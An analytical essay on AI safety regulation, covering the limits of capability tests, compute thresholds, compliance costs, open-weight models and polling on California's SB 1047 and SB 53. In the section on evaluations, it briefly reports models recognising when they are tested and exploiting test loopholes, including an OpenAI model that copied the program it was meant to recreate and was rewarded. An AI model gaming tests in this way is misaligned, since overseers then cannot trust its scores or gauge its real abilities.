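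By September 2026 OpenAI no longer wanted to wait. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) cited a "recent jump in capabilities" to explain why the company now supported some bills it had not endorsed before. OpenAI had an interest in shaping any future law, but a company does not usually exaggerate the dangers of its own products to be regulated more strictly.

### What tests can establish

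A capability evaluation gives a model tasks, such as answering questions about laboratory work or breaking into a computer network, and measures how many it completes. A genuine success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may only reflect limits in the testers' tools, instructions or time.

Those conditions can matter a great deal. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, participants had five hours and a version of GPT-4 that could not browse the web or run data analysis, whereas a real attacker might have months and better tools. Partway through its experiment, RAND added a team with long experience of language models, after some other teams had struggled to get past the chatbots' safeguards. Walsh notes that this team's average score was almost double that of comparable teams. Its members were also good at reading the scientific literature, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came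 from their skill with chatbots. An evaluation that uses unskilled testers may still miss what a skilled user could do.

Even thousands of clean results leave room for failure. Suppose that a developer tries 3,000 times to get dangerous help from a model and never succeeds. If p is the chance that any one attempt works, the highest value of p consistent with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is given by:

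(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

If users make a million similar attempts, as many as 1,000 could succeed. The calculation assumes that users' attempts resemble the testers', but attackers will look for methods the testers did not think of. Bengio's interim report described evaluations as "spot checks" that provide no quantitative guarantee of safety.

Evaluations have since become harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues found that models more often distinguish a test from real use, and more often exploit loopholes in the test. If a model recognises a test, the test can miss a dangerous ability, and if it exploits a loophole, such as by finding the answers, its score can be inflated. Axios describes an OpenAI model that copied the program it was supposed to recreate, and the training process rewarded it for success. The score was not evidence that the model could write the program,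 although the way it obtained the copy revealed an ability the test was not designed to measure.

A good measurement of capability is still not an estimate of risk. The expected harm from a biological attack depends on at least four things:

expected harm = people newly able to attack × share who try × chance of success × damage per success

A capability evaluation helps to estimate how many more people could attack and perhaps their chance of success. It does not measure how many people want to attack, because that does not depend on the model. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* sets out a way to fill this gap by combining test results with historical cases, expert judgments and the frequency of similar events. The paper also notes that experts still disagree about how seriously to take the threat, particularly from people acting alone. Experts can therefore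 accept the same test result and still disagree sharply about whether it justifies a law.

Testing also creates risk. A developer may have to remove a model's safeguards and give it realistic targets to find the limit of its abilities, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face breach. A law that requires more demanding tests should also require the developer to contain the model during those tests.

These limits count against a law that makes developers prove their models safe. A law could still require developers to test their models and add safeguards when the results are worrying or inconclusive, as several companies did in 2025. But if no test can rule out danger in any highly capable model, every new frontier model would need the strongest safeguards, and the tests would no longer help developers decide which models need them.

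### What a compute threshold can identify

A law must also specify which developers have to run the tests. Meta's largest Llama model of July 2024 had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb for training computation, that took 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is nearly four times the EU's threshold but only 38% of SB 1047's, so the model would have faced the EU's stricter duties and none of California's. Heim and Koessler estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the computation used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, developers would go from 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 in a little over eight months.

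Nobody had strong evidence for either figure. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, complained that no government had justified its choice of number, and that researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities would appear at which scale. The Assembly committee conceded much of this in its analysis, *SB 1047*. It considered critical harm from GPT-4 "possible, but unlikely", and accepted that a 10^25 model might one day be capable of it and that 10^26 models might prove harmless. The committee's answer was to let the state revise the number from 2027.

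Hooker's main objection to compute thresholds was that small models keep improving. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters easily outperformed Falcon with 180 billion, and another 8-billion-parameter model, Aya 23, outperformed BLOOM, which was more than 20 times its size. A compute threshold counts operations, not parameters, so these comparisons are less damaging than they look. A small model that trains on far more text can use as much computation as a large one. But better data and methods do reduce the computation needed. The interim report estimated that efficiency improved by a factor of 1.5 to 3 each year. At those rates, developers could match the performance of a 10^26 FLOP model with only 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP after 11 months to two and a half years, and a fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to catch.

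Developers can also make a model more capable after the main training run. *Training Compute Thresholds* cites estimates that such improvements can be equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation. A fivefold gain would make the 3.8 × 10^25 model perform like one trained with 1.9 × 10^26, well above California's threshold, though its recorded training computation would hardly change. Bengio and colleagues found that gains increasingly come from this later stage, and from letting a model use more computation while it works on an answer.

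Extra computation at the time of answering is particularly awkward for regulators. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that it could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as one above it. However, a GPT-4-level model might not make good use of 100,000 times as much computation. A legislature could try to count this computation too, but the total would depend on how each customer used the model, and the developer could not know it in advance. Developers can also train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, which is known as distillation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this among the ways to obtain similar capabilities while staying below a threshold.

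Fine-tuning was the weakest point in SB 1047's own arithmetic. The bill made a company that fine-tuned a covered model responsible for the result only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The Assembly committee compared this with OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. For a 405-billion-parameter model, the same rule of thumb gives:

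200,000 tokens: 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^5) ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

SB 1047's threshold: 3 × 10^25 FLOP, about 60 million times as much

A customer could have changed a model's behaviour substantially, though not necessarily dangerously, while staying far below the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. Much of the responsibility would then have stayed with the original developer. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of so many possible versions. The final bill required only reasonable care, not a guarantee, but it kept the same threshold.

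Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the threshold is only a first filter for identifying which developers must look for danger. Heim and Koessler want test results, rather than computation, to determine most safeguards. They accept that capability tests and risk estimates track danger better than computation does, but these are much harder to measure, while an outsider such as a cloud provider can check how much computation a company used. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, likewise treats the threshold as a regulatory trigger.

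Requiring tests only above a compute threshold works well when a large model turns out to be harmless, because its developer loses only the cost of the tests and paperwork. It works much less well for small models that turn out to be dangerous, since nobody has to test them, an objection Newsom made in his veto message. Testing every model would close this gap, but Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* points out that it would also impose the cost on start-ups, which a threshold spares. Heim and Koessler suggest adding other criteria, such as the number of users or the results of capability tests, as regulators learn more.

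Hooker proposed a threshold that moves automatically, set at a percentile of the models released each year, and a risk index that combines several measures. This would keep the number of regulated models manageable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* illustrates the problem with a fixed threshold, forecasting that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. But a percentile always selects some models, even in a year when none is dangerous, and misses some dangerous ones in a year when there are many. Developers also could not be sure before training whether a model would be regulated, and that certainty is one of the main advantages of a threshold based on computation.

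Current laws combine compute thresholds with other criteria in different ways. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, but the Commission can include models below it or exempt models above it. California's SB 53 uses 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26 FLOP. A revenue test protects small companies more directly than SB 1047's training-cost test did, but it can exempt a well-funded start-up with a powerful model and few sales.

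Lehane wants federal rules based on capabilities that apply only to the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems. Such rules would match the danger more closely than a threshold based on computation. But a regulator can measure a model's capabilities only after someone has trained and tested it, so Congress would still need a simpler criterion, such as computation or revenue, to decide which companies must run the tests.

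## Whether safety rules slow innovation

Even if the danger justifies making some developers test their models, the tests and paperwork take time and money. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 predicted that this burden would be heavy. Most of their predictions were vague, so the table restates each one as an observable outcome.

| Prediction in 2024 | What should happen if it is right |
| --- | --- |
| Developers will leave California | Frontier developers move their offices or staff elsewhere faster than before |
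| Open-weight releases will stop | Companies under the law keep weights private that they would otherwise have published |
| Start-ups will bear heavy costs | Small companies spend a much larger share of their budgets on compliance than large ones |
| Large firms will become entrenched | Fewer new companies reach the frontier, and the leaders' market share grows |
| China will overtake | Chinese models catch up because American releases slow down |

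Most of the American evidence comes from California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

### What compliance costs

The available figures are forsecasts, not records of what developers have spent. According to Rinehart (2025) in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, the Commerce Department expected the reports that companies would have had to file under President Biden's executive order to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 hours for each of the 15 companies that it thought might have to report. Three trade associations replied that the figure was much too low. They may have been right, because officials often guess at such numbers. In a 2018 review, federal auditors found one estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

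For New York's RAISE Act, Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several chatbots to read the bill and estimate the work for a frontier developer. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. A chatbot's guess is weak evidence, though the draft was stricter than the final law and still required regular outside audits. Even the highest guess, at the $395 an hour that Rinehart gives elsewhere as the market rate for some software engineers, comes to little for a large company:

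2,810 hours × $395 = about $1.1 million

share of $500 million in annual revenue: 0.22%

SB 53's main duties cover only developers with more revenue than that, so their share would be smaller still.

Estimated compliance costs in the EU are also low. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) assumes that a developer assigns five extra staff to each model for several months, pays for an outside evaluation and sets up a quality management system. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, these measures would cost about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of an investment of nearly €2 billion. The share rises to 1.34% for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, because much of the cost is fixed.

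The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and comparing compliance costs with €2 billion helps its case because that figure includes chips the company can reuse. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training a 10^26 FLOP model at around $100 million, and compliance would be about 1.5% of that. The Future Society's estimate was also based on an early European Parliament draft, not the law the EU adopted.

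Critics of the EU's AI Act often quote higher figures. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats estimates that compliance costs as much as €400,000 and raises development costs by as much as 17%. Both figures can be true of the same project only if its development costs about €2.4 million. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of frontier training programmes in the hundreds of millions of dollars, so the 17% figure applies to much smaller products.

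Some of this work is not new. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compared a draft of the EU's code with public documents from more than a dozen companies and found that existing statements matched many of the code's safety measures. For a company that already does what its documents describe, the main added expense would be demonstrating compliance.

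All these forecasts leave out delay, which could cost far more than paperwork. If a model would earn $1 billion a year, releasing it two weeks late costs up to $38 million in sales, about 35 times the highest estimate for the RAISE bill. SB 53 causes little delay, because a developer may publish the required report at release and needs no approval. SB 1047 would have banned any release that posed an unreasonable risk, and a cautious legal department might have held a model back for weeks while it decided what counted as unreasonable.

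Meta kept an advanced model out of the EU in the summer of 2024, but it is hard to connect that decision to the AI Act. The Act's duties for model developers didn't apply until a year later. Meta may have been anticipating them, but it was already subject to European privacy law. The EU has since agreed to scale back the Act, which a team of 36 people enforces, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. That decision suggests European politicians took complaints about lost innovation seriously, but it isn't evidence of how much innovation Europe had lost.

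### Start-ups and the largest companies

SB 53 applies to a start-up only if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* found fewer than ten developers with models above even 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that passes the compute threshold but has no more than $500 million in revenue need only produce a short report on each model (covering matters such as its release date, languages and intended uses), report serious incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to answer the bill's opponents. The prediction that start-ups would face heavy direct costs is therefore wrong for this law.

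Outside audits could be more expensive. An Illinois law passed in July 2026 requires them every year, and the Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) objects that no infrastructure exists to carry them out credibly. If auditors are scarce, the biggest developers can hire them first, and a younger company newly covered by the law may have to wait or pay more. This is a reasonable worry about a new profession, but nobody yet knows how large the effect will be.

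The argument that safety rules entrench the largest developers gained support when those developers began to ask for regulation. The Next Web points out that a well-resourced laboratory already does everything on OpenAI's list of proposed federal rules, while a smaller company would "have to build a department" to comply. In Illinois, the technology lobby fought the audit law without OpenAI or Anthropic, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, judged that the strictest parts of a draft EU code were "(mostly) feasible for big companies" (*Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

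But companies would also accept rules that cost them little, so their support doesn't settle the question. Market conditions are more informative. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes an "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly" that faced growing competition by August 2026. Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was handling 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for software developers had handled at the end of March. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model, at 60% of the price.

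Frontier development is still concentrated in a few companies, but training costs explain this much better than state law does. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and forecasts for late 2027 run from $1 billion to $3 billion per model. A compliance bill of $1 million or $2 million will not stop a company that can raise that much. Liability might have, since investors cannot easily put a limit on damages, but SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's duty of reasonable care.

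### Relocation and investment

There is little evidence on whether developers are leaving California, and relocation would be a poor measure of SB 53's burden. The law defines a frontier developer by the model it has trained, not by where it is headquartered. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. As with SB 1047, a developer would therefore gain little by moving, and it might stay even if the rules were very expensive.

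Anthropic supported SB 53 and OpenAI backed four more California bills in 2026, which is weak evidence that neither company plans to leave the state. SB 53 has not visibly hurt sales either. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion in August 2026, but demand for its models was growing so fast that a modest loss from regulation would not show in that figure.

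Investment totals have the same problem, because AI funding can reach a record in a year when start-ups are seriously harmed. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that very large deals made up about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide. If a rule cut all other AI investment by a third, total investment would fall by only about 9%, and a rise of about 12% in very large deals would hide the loss.

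Even the choice of countries can change the investment figures. In the same paper, computing infrastructure accounts for 65% of AI venture capital in Europe in 2025, but only 28% in the EU's member states. Anyone who compares investment before and after a law needs to look at the individual deals.

### Venture investment after Europe's privacy law

Economists have studied how venture investment changed after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that the EU adopted in April 2016 and began to apply in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) uses deals from two commercial databases, Crunchbase and VentureXpert, to compare the change in investment in EU ventures with the change in the United States and the rest of the world. The comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced all regions alike,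 such as a worldwide boom. The final version, published in *Marketing Science*, uses data from more than two years before the EU adopted the law to almost a year after it took effect, according to the journal's publisher, INFORMS.

A study found that investment in EU ventures fell after the GDPR. DCI's *GDPR Data Regulation Hurts EU Economic Growth*, a press release on an early version of the study, reports that the number of monthly deals fell by 26.1% and the average amount raised per deal by 33.8%. AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished In The Wake Of GDPR* reports a 36% relative drop in investment, the figure in the final version. According to the abstract, the losses were largest for new, data-related and consumer businesses, and were much smaller between 2016 and 2018, before the law applied.

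A relative drop does not have to mean that investment in Europe fell. If it stays flat while investment elsewhere grows by half, this method shows a fall of a third. The comparison group is also imperfect, because American companies with European users had to obey the GDPR too. Wagman disclosed support from Data Catalyst, whose research arm issued the press release, though that does not make the numbers wrong.

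The short period also matters because investors may retreat from a new law and return once they understand it. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, a follow-up with data from 2014 to 2019, finds that American investors made fewer EU deals after the law took effect. They also joined more deals led by European investors, which offset part of the loss.

The result is a good reason to take the innovation-first position seriously, because it shows that a technology law can coincide with a large loss of investment within a year. But there are strong reasons to doubt that frontier safety laws would have the same effect. The GDPR applied to young companies whose business depended on personal data, while SB 53 affects almost no start-ups. GDPR fines could reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, or $2.6 billion for a company with $65 billion in revenue, whereas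 SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. Venture capitalists deciding whether to back a small advertising company also face a different choice from investors who supply billions to a frontier developer.

If a strict law made developers withdraw their models, it could affect thousands of businesses that the law doesn't mention, including start-ups that build on those models.

### Open weights and the gap with China

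Open-weight releases did not stop. Mozilla reports that a major American laboratory returned to open weights in the summer of 2026, and that Washington debated a ban on them but declined to adopt one. On 1 December Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which became the best American open-weight model, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

Ergo is a weaker test of the prediction than it seems, because it may be too small for SB 53 to cover. Raschka's label for the model indicates 1.1 trillion parameters, of which only 55 billion are active for any one token. The rule of thumb for training computation uses the active number in such cases:

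tokens needed to reach the threshold: 10^26 ÷ (6 × 5.5 × 10^10) ≈ 300 trillion

That is about 19 times as much text as Meta used for its largest Llama model in 2024. Unless Amazon used an enormous amount of computation in later stages of training, Ergo falls below the threshold. Amazon might still have to publish a safety framework if it has trained a larger model. Either way, SB 53 does not require a developer to control copies of a model or take reasonable care over what strangers do with them, which were the duties Meta and Mozilla had feared in 2024.

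Raschka also measures how far open models are behind closed ones. For each open model, he counts the time from the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat its score on a common index to the day the open model's weights became public. The table combines his results with release dates from Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*.

| Open-weight model | Country | Weights published | Days behind at release |
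| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | December 2026 | 175 |

Ion Stoica predicted that foreign open models would overtake American ones within a year if SB 1047 passed. Newsom vetoed the bill, and Chinese developers took the lead anyway. Lambert lists important releases from six companies in the first eight months of 2025. Five of those companies were Chinese, and the only American one was OpenAI, which released gpt-oss. SB 53 was not yet in force, so it cannot have caused this shift. Cloutier and colleagues mention a commercial motive for keeping weights private, which is that the leading laboratories lose their profit margins if free models are nearly as good as paid ones.

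The United States still leads China at the frontier. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the index, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open model, from Moonshot, scored 337. An American model had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind the frontier, which put it about three months behind Kimi.

The size of the gap depends on what is measured and when. Mozilla put it at about four months in September. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a wider gap in computer security, which matters more to the safety argument than general ability does. Raschka's comparison also leaves out models that laboratories have built but not released, so the American lead could be larger or smaller than it suggests.

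The leading Chinese laboratories' delay fell from 130 days to 64 while California introduced SB 53. An opponent of regulation could cite this, but it would support the prediction only if American developers had slowed down. Raschka's index suggests they hadn't, since the best closed model reached 323 in June 2026, 337 by the start of September and 368 by December. Progress might have been faster without SB 53, but the simplest explanation of the narrower gap is that Chinese developers improved faster.

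### What would test a stricter law

None of this shows what SB 1047 would have done. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the provisions of SB 1047 that the later law dropped or softened, including annual audits, the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and penalties tied to the cost of computing.

Some free-market critics accept the lighter approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report on the California, New York and Illinois laws, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Writing for the same institute in 2025, Rinehart objected to a draft of New York's law that combined audits with a separate ban on unreasonably risky releases. He asked why a developer should have to meet a second standard if a thorough audit finds no unreasonable risk. SB 1047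 had the same combination, so its critics can welcome SB 53 without giving up their objections to the earlier bill.

The laws are also new. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and the EU could not enforce its duties for model developers until August 2026. Costs may rise as officials fill in the details. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats basic questions, such as how detailed a safety framework must be, as still open. The three state laws share definitions and core duties, which should spare developers the worst of the predicted patchwork. But the GW Regulatory Studies Center argues that the three laws together bring American rules close to the EU's.

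A good test needs developers that are alike except for the law they face. Comparing California with Texas fails because SB 53 follows the model, not the headquarters. Europe offers a better comparison, since companies often release the same model on both sides of the Atlantic. Suppose that models above the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold used to reach Europe 10 days after America and now take 40, while the delay for smaller models has grown from 10 days to 25. The extra delay from the stricter duties is then:

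(40 − 10) − (25 − 10) = 15 days

Privacy law and translation affect both groups, so the subtraction removes most of their influence. Researchers could also look for models trained with just less compute than a threshold. If many developers trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and hardly any with 1.1 × 10^26, that would be good evidence that the duties are burdensome, because developers would be accepting weaker models to avoid them.

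Neither method would be precise with so few frontier developers, and neither would measure the effect of SB 1047's liability rules unless some jurisdiction adopted them. Illinois's experience will at least show what annual audits cost. California has no similar plan to measure its own law's costs. The yearly reports that SB 53 requires from January 2027 cover incidents, whistleblowers and the law's definitions, not developers' spending or delayed releases.

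## What the opinion polls showed

In the summer of 2024, both sides of the debate over SB 1047 claimed public support. Senator Wiener's office cited "overwhelming, bipartisan support" in the polls, while the California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll in which opponents of the bill easily outnumbered supporters. Support ranged from 28% in one poll to 78% in another, probably mostly because respondents read different things before they answered.

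### Seven polls on one bill

People who already had a position on AI regulation were behind all seven polls. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), conducted for the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm sponsored the bill, put support at 77%. Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) reports a national YouGov poll for a group linked to another sponsor. The Chamber hired the polling firm Bold Decision, whose partner Rosenblatt (2024) set out the questions and answers in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*.

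The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that wants stricter regulation, ran the other four polls. Its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) contains the July questionnaire, and its *Poll: Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047* summarises a poll from early August. The American Prospect reported the result of a third, from late August. In September the institute wrote the fourth with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, and published the results as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

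| Sponsor and dates in 2024 | People asked (margin of error) | What they read about the bill | For | Against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Center for AI Safety, 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters (±3.5) | Companies must test for catastrophic risks and add "reasonable safeguards" | 77% | Not stated |
| AI Policy Institute, 9 July | 1,000 Californians (±5.2) | Safety tests and liability for catastrophes, with arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
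| AI Policy Institute, 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters (±4.9) | Safety tests and liability for catastrophes | 65% | 25% |
| California Chamber of Commerce, 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters (±3.1) | A new state agency, fines on "small startup companies", and jobs leaving the state | 28% | 46% |
| AI Policy Institute, late August | Californians | Safety tests and liability for catastrophes, with arguments from both sides | 70% | Not stated |
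| Economic Security Project Action, 11–13 September | 1,136 US registered voters (±3.1) | Almost the same words as in the Center for AI Safety's poll | 78% | 12% |
| AI Policy Institute with Dean Ball, 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters (±3.5) | Safety protocols, audits, a state board and lawsuits, with arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

### What people read before they answered

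The Center for AI Safety's pollster described a proposal to make companies test their most powerful new systems before release. If the tests showed that a system could shut down the power grid or help create biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards" or the Attorney General could hold it accountable. This wording is hard to object to. It includes no argument against the bill and doesn't mention the size of the penalties or the new state agency in the draft at the time.

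Four months later YouGov gave voters across the United States nearly the same description of the bill, adding that it had passed and could affect the whole country. Support was 78%, almost exactly the same as in California in May. The description had hardly changed even though the August amendments had changed the bill a lot, so the two polls mostly measured reactions to the description. In a press release after the veto, quoted in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, the bill's sponsors still counted "77% of California voters" as part of their coalition.

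YouGov also asked whether Governor Newsom should sign the bill, and 80% said yes and 20% said no. There was no "not sure" result, although 10% had just given that answer about the bill itself. Only 12% had opposed the bill, so at least 8% of the sample wanted a veto without having said they were against it. When the AI Policy Institute asked Californians the same thing in July and let them say they were unsure, 52% wanted Newsom to sign, 14% wanted a veto and 34% did not know.

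People in the Chamber's poll first read that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. Then they read that SB 1047 would create an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". They also read that small start-ups might be fined tens of millions of dollars for failing to implement "orders from state bureaucrats", and that some people thought such rules would drive companies and jobs away. The question contained nothing about testing or catastrophic harm.

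Some of this was accurate, since the early August draft did include a new agency and fines that could run to tens of millions of dollars. But the bill applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on a single model, which was more than anyone was known to have spent. Developers would also have written their own safety plans, and the fines were for breaking the law, not for disobeying an official. Denise Davis, speaking for the Chamber, told The American Prospect that the question came directly from language in the bill. Wiener called the version in the question "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

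Both descriptions were one-sided, but the Chamber's was further from the truth. The Center's pollster left out the costs of a real bill, while the Chamber's pollster described fines on companies that the bill did not cover. Even so, as Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action pointed out, the Chamber's poll did not find a majority against the bill.

### Why chance cannot explain the gap

A margin of error is the amount by which a result could be wrong just because of who happened to be in the sample. For a random sample of 1,000 people it is about 3 points either way, at the usual 95% confidence level. The AI Policy Institute's margins were larger, probably because weighting the answers to match the population makes them less precise. The margin for the difference between two polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. Suppose that the late-August poll had the largest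 margin in the table, 5.2 points. Its difference from the Chamber's poll is then:

gap in support: 70% − 28% = 42 points

margin of error for the gap: √(5.2² + 3.1²) ≈ 6 points

The 42-point gap is seven times the margin of error. Californians did not change their minds that quickly either, since the institute found 65% support on 4 and 5 August and the Chamber's poll began on 9 August. The samples may have differed in ways that the margin of error does not cover, because online panels consist of people who chose to join them. But those differences would have to be enormous to produce a gap that large, so wording is by far the most likely cause. The surest test would be to give each wording to a random half of the same sample.

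Chance alone would not usually produce the rise from 59% to 70% in the institute's own polls either. It looks like growing support for the bill, but between July and early August opposition rose too, from 20% to 25%, and the share of people who were unsure fell from 22% to 10%. Among those who had an opinion, support was:

July: 59 ÷ (59 + 20) = 75%

early August: 65 ÷ (65 + 25) = 72%

September, with Ball: 62 ÷ (62 + 25) = 71%

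More people had formed an opinion, but those who had were no more likely to support the bill than before. The late-August poll may be an exception, but The American Prospect reports only its level of support.

Supporters also overstated what the polling showed about tech workers. Wiener's office said that tech workers were more likely than the general public to support the bill. In *New Poll*, the AI Policy Institute's summary of its July survey, 64% of voters in the industry were in favour, 5 points more than among all respondents. If 100 of the 1,000 people in the sample worked in tech, the margin of error for them was about 10 points. The poll is good evidence that tech workers did not overwhelmingly oppose the bill, but not that they supported it more than other people did.

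### What a balanced question would contain

A fair question about SB 1047 would name the companies it covered, their main duties and the penalties. It would then give the best argument from each side at similar length, with half the sample reading the opponents' argument first and half the supporters'. Respondents could say they were unsure, and the survey would not mention 11 million jobs or a biological attack just before the question.

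Ball and the institute's director, Daniel Colson, came closest to this in September. Their question listed safety protocols, audits, certified compliance, a new state board and lawsuits by the Attorney General. It also presented opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source models, and supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Of the respondents, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

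The poll question left out the $100 million threshold, which would probably have reassured people, and the size of the fines, which might have worried them. It also gave the supporters' argument last. But a critic of the bill had agreed to the wording, so the poll is the best single estimate of what likely voters in California thought of the bill.

Support was lower in the later questions of the same poll. When people read a fuller case against the bill, including the argument that long-term risks were a matter for the federal government, 54% agreed more with its supporters and 28% with its opponents. When they also learned who was on each side, the split was 48% to 33%. Agreement with the supporters fell from 61% to 50% among Democrats but hardly changed among Republicans. The listed critics included Nancy Pelosi and the supporters included Elon Musk, which may explain the difference, although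 the arguments had changed as well. The bill led in every version, but its lead shrank from 37 points to 15.

Wording also explains an apparent conflict over which government should act. In the Chamber's poll, 51% thought AI safety policy was best handled at the federal level and 25% at the state level. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, and 34% wanted only federal rules. A voter who prefers a national law but wants a state law until there is one could have given the more popular answer in both polls. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that half of likely voters nationwide would let states regulate until Congress acts, another 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely, and 16% would bar them from regulating AI.

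### Support for safety testing in general

Californians supported safety rules in general more than they supported SB 1047. In the institute's July 2024 poll, 74% supported requiring safety measures for advanced models and 5% opposed it. Only 59% of the same respondents supported SB 1047 after reading the arguments, and 53% supported the new agency that would have overseen it. Support for the bill also depended more on party. Two-thirds of Republicans supported the safety measures, but only 44% supported the bill.

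YouGov questioned 1,601 California adults in June and July 2025 for the *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025), which was not part of a campaign for a bill. Of those questioned, 77% agreed that the government should require companies to test their most advanced systems and provide a detailed plan for preventing harm. The Carnegie Endowment was not neutral, since Carnegie's Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had helped lead Newsom's expert group, and people tend to agree with a statement presented without a counterargument. Still, the result matches the Center for AI Safety's 77% from a year earlier. The Center's figure was probably a reasonable estimate of support for compulsory testing, even though its allies used it as an estimate of support for SB 1047.

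National polls give similar results. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a 2025 Gallup survey in which 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, and only 16% thought each company should be allowed to write its own. For testing before release, 72% wanted independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies. These answers don't quite amount to support for SB 1047, which would have left the testing to developers and had auditors check their compliance. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% of adults wanted an independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky one, a power SB 1047 would not have given any agency.

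Respondents to the same Verasight survey may not have held these opinions firmly. They had to either support or oppose each rule. Another question asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge whether a model was safe, and 56% chose the option saying they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Some of the support for particular rules may therefore reflect a general wish for caution rather than a view on how testing should work.

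Distrust of companies is probably one source of that wish. In the Center for AI Safety's poll, 66% of California voters did not trust AI companies to focus adequately on safety. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. In Verasight's survey, 43% thought the companies' proposals for regulating themselves were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public.

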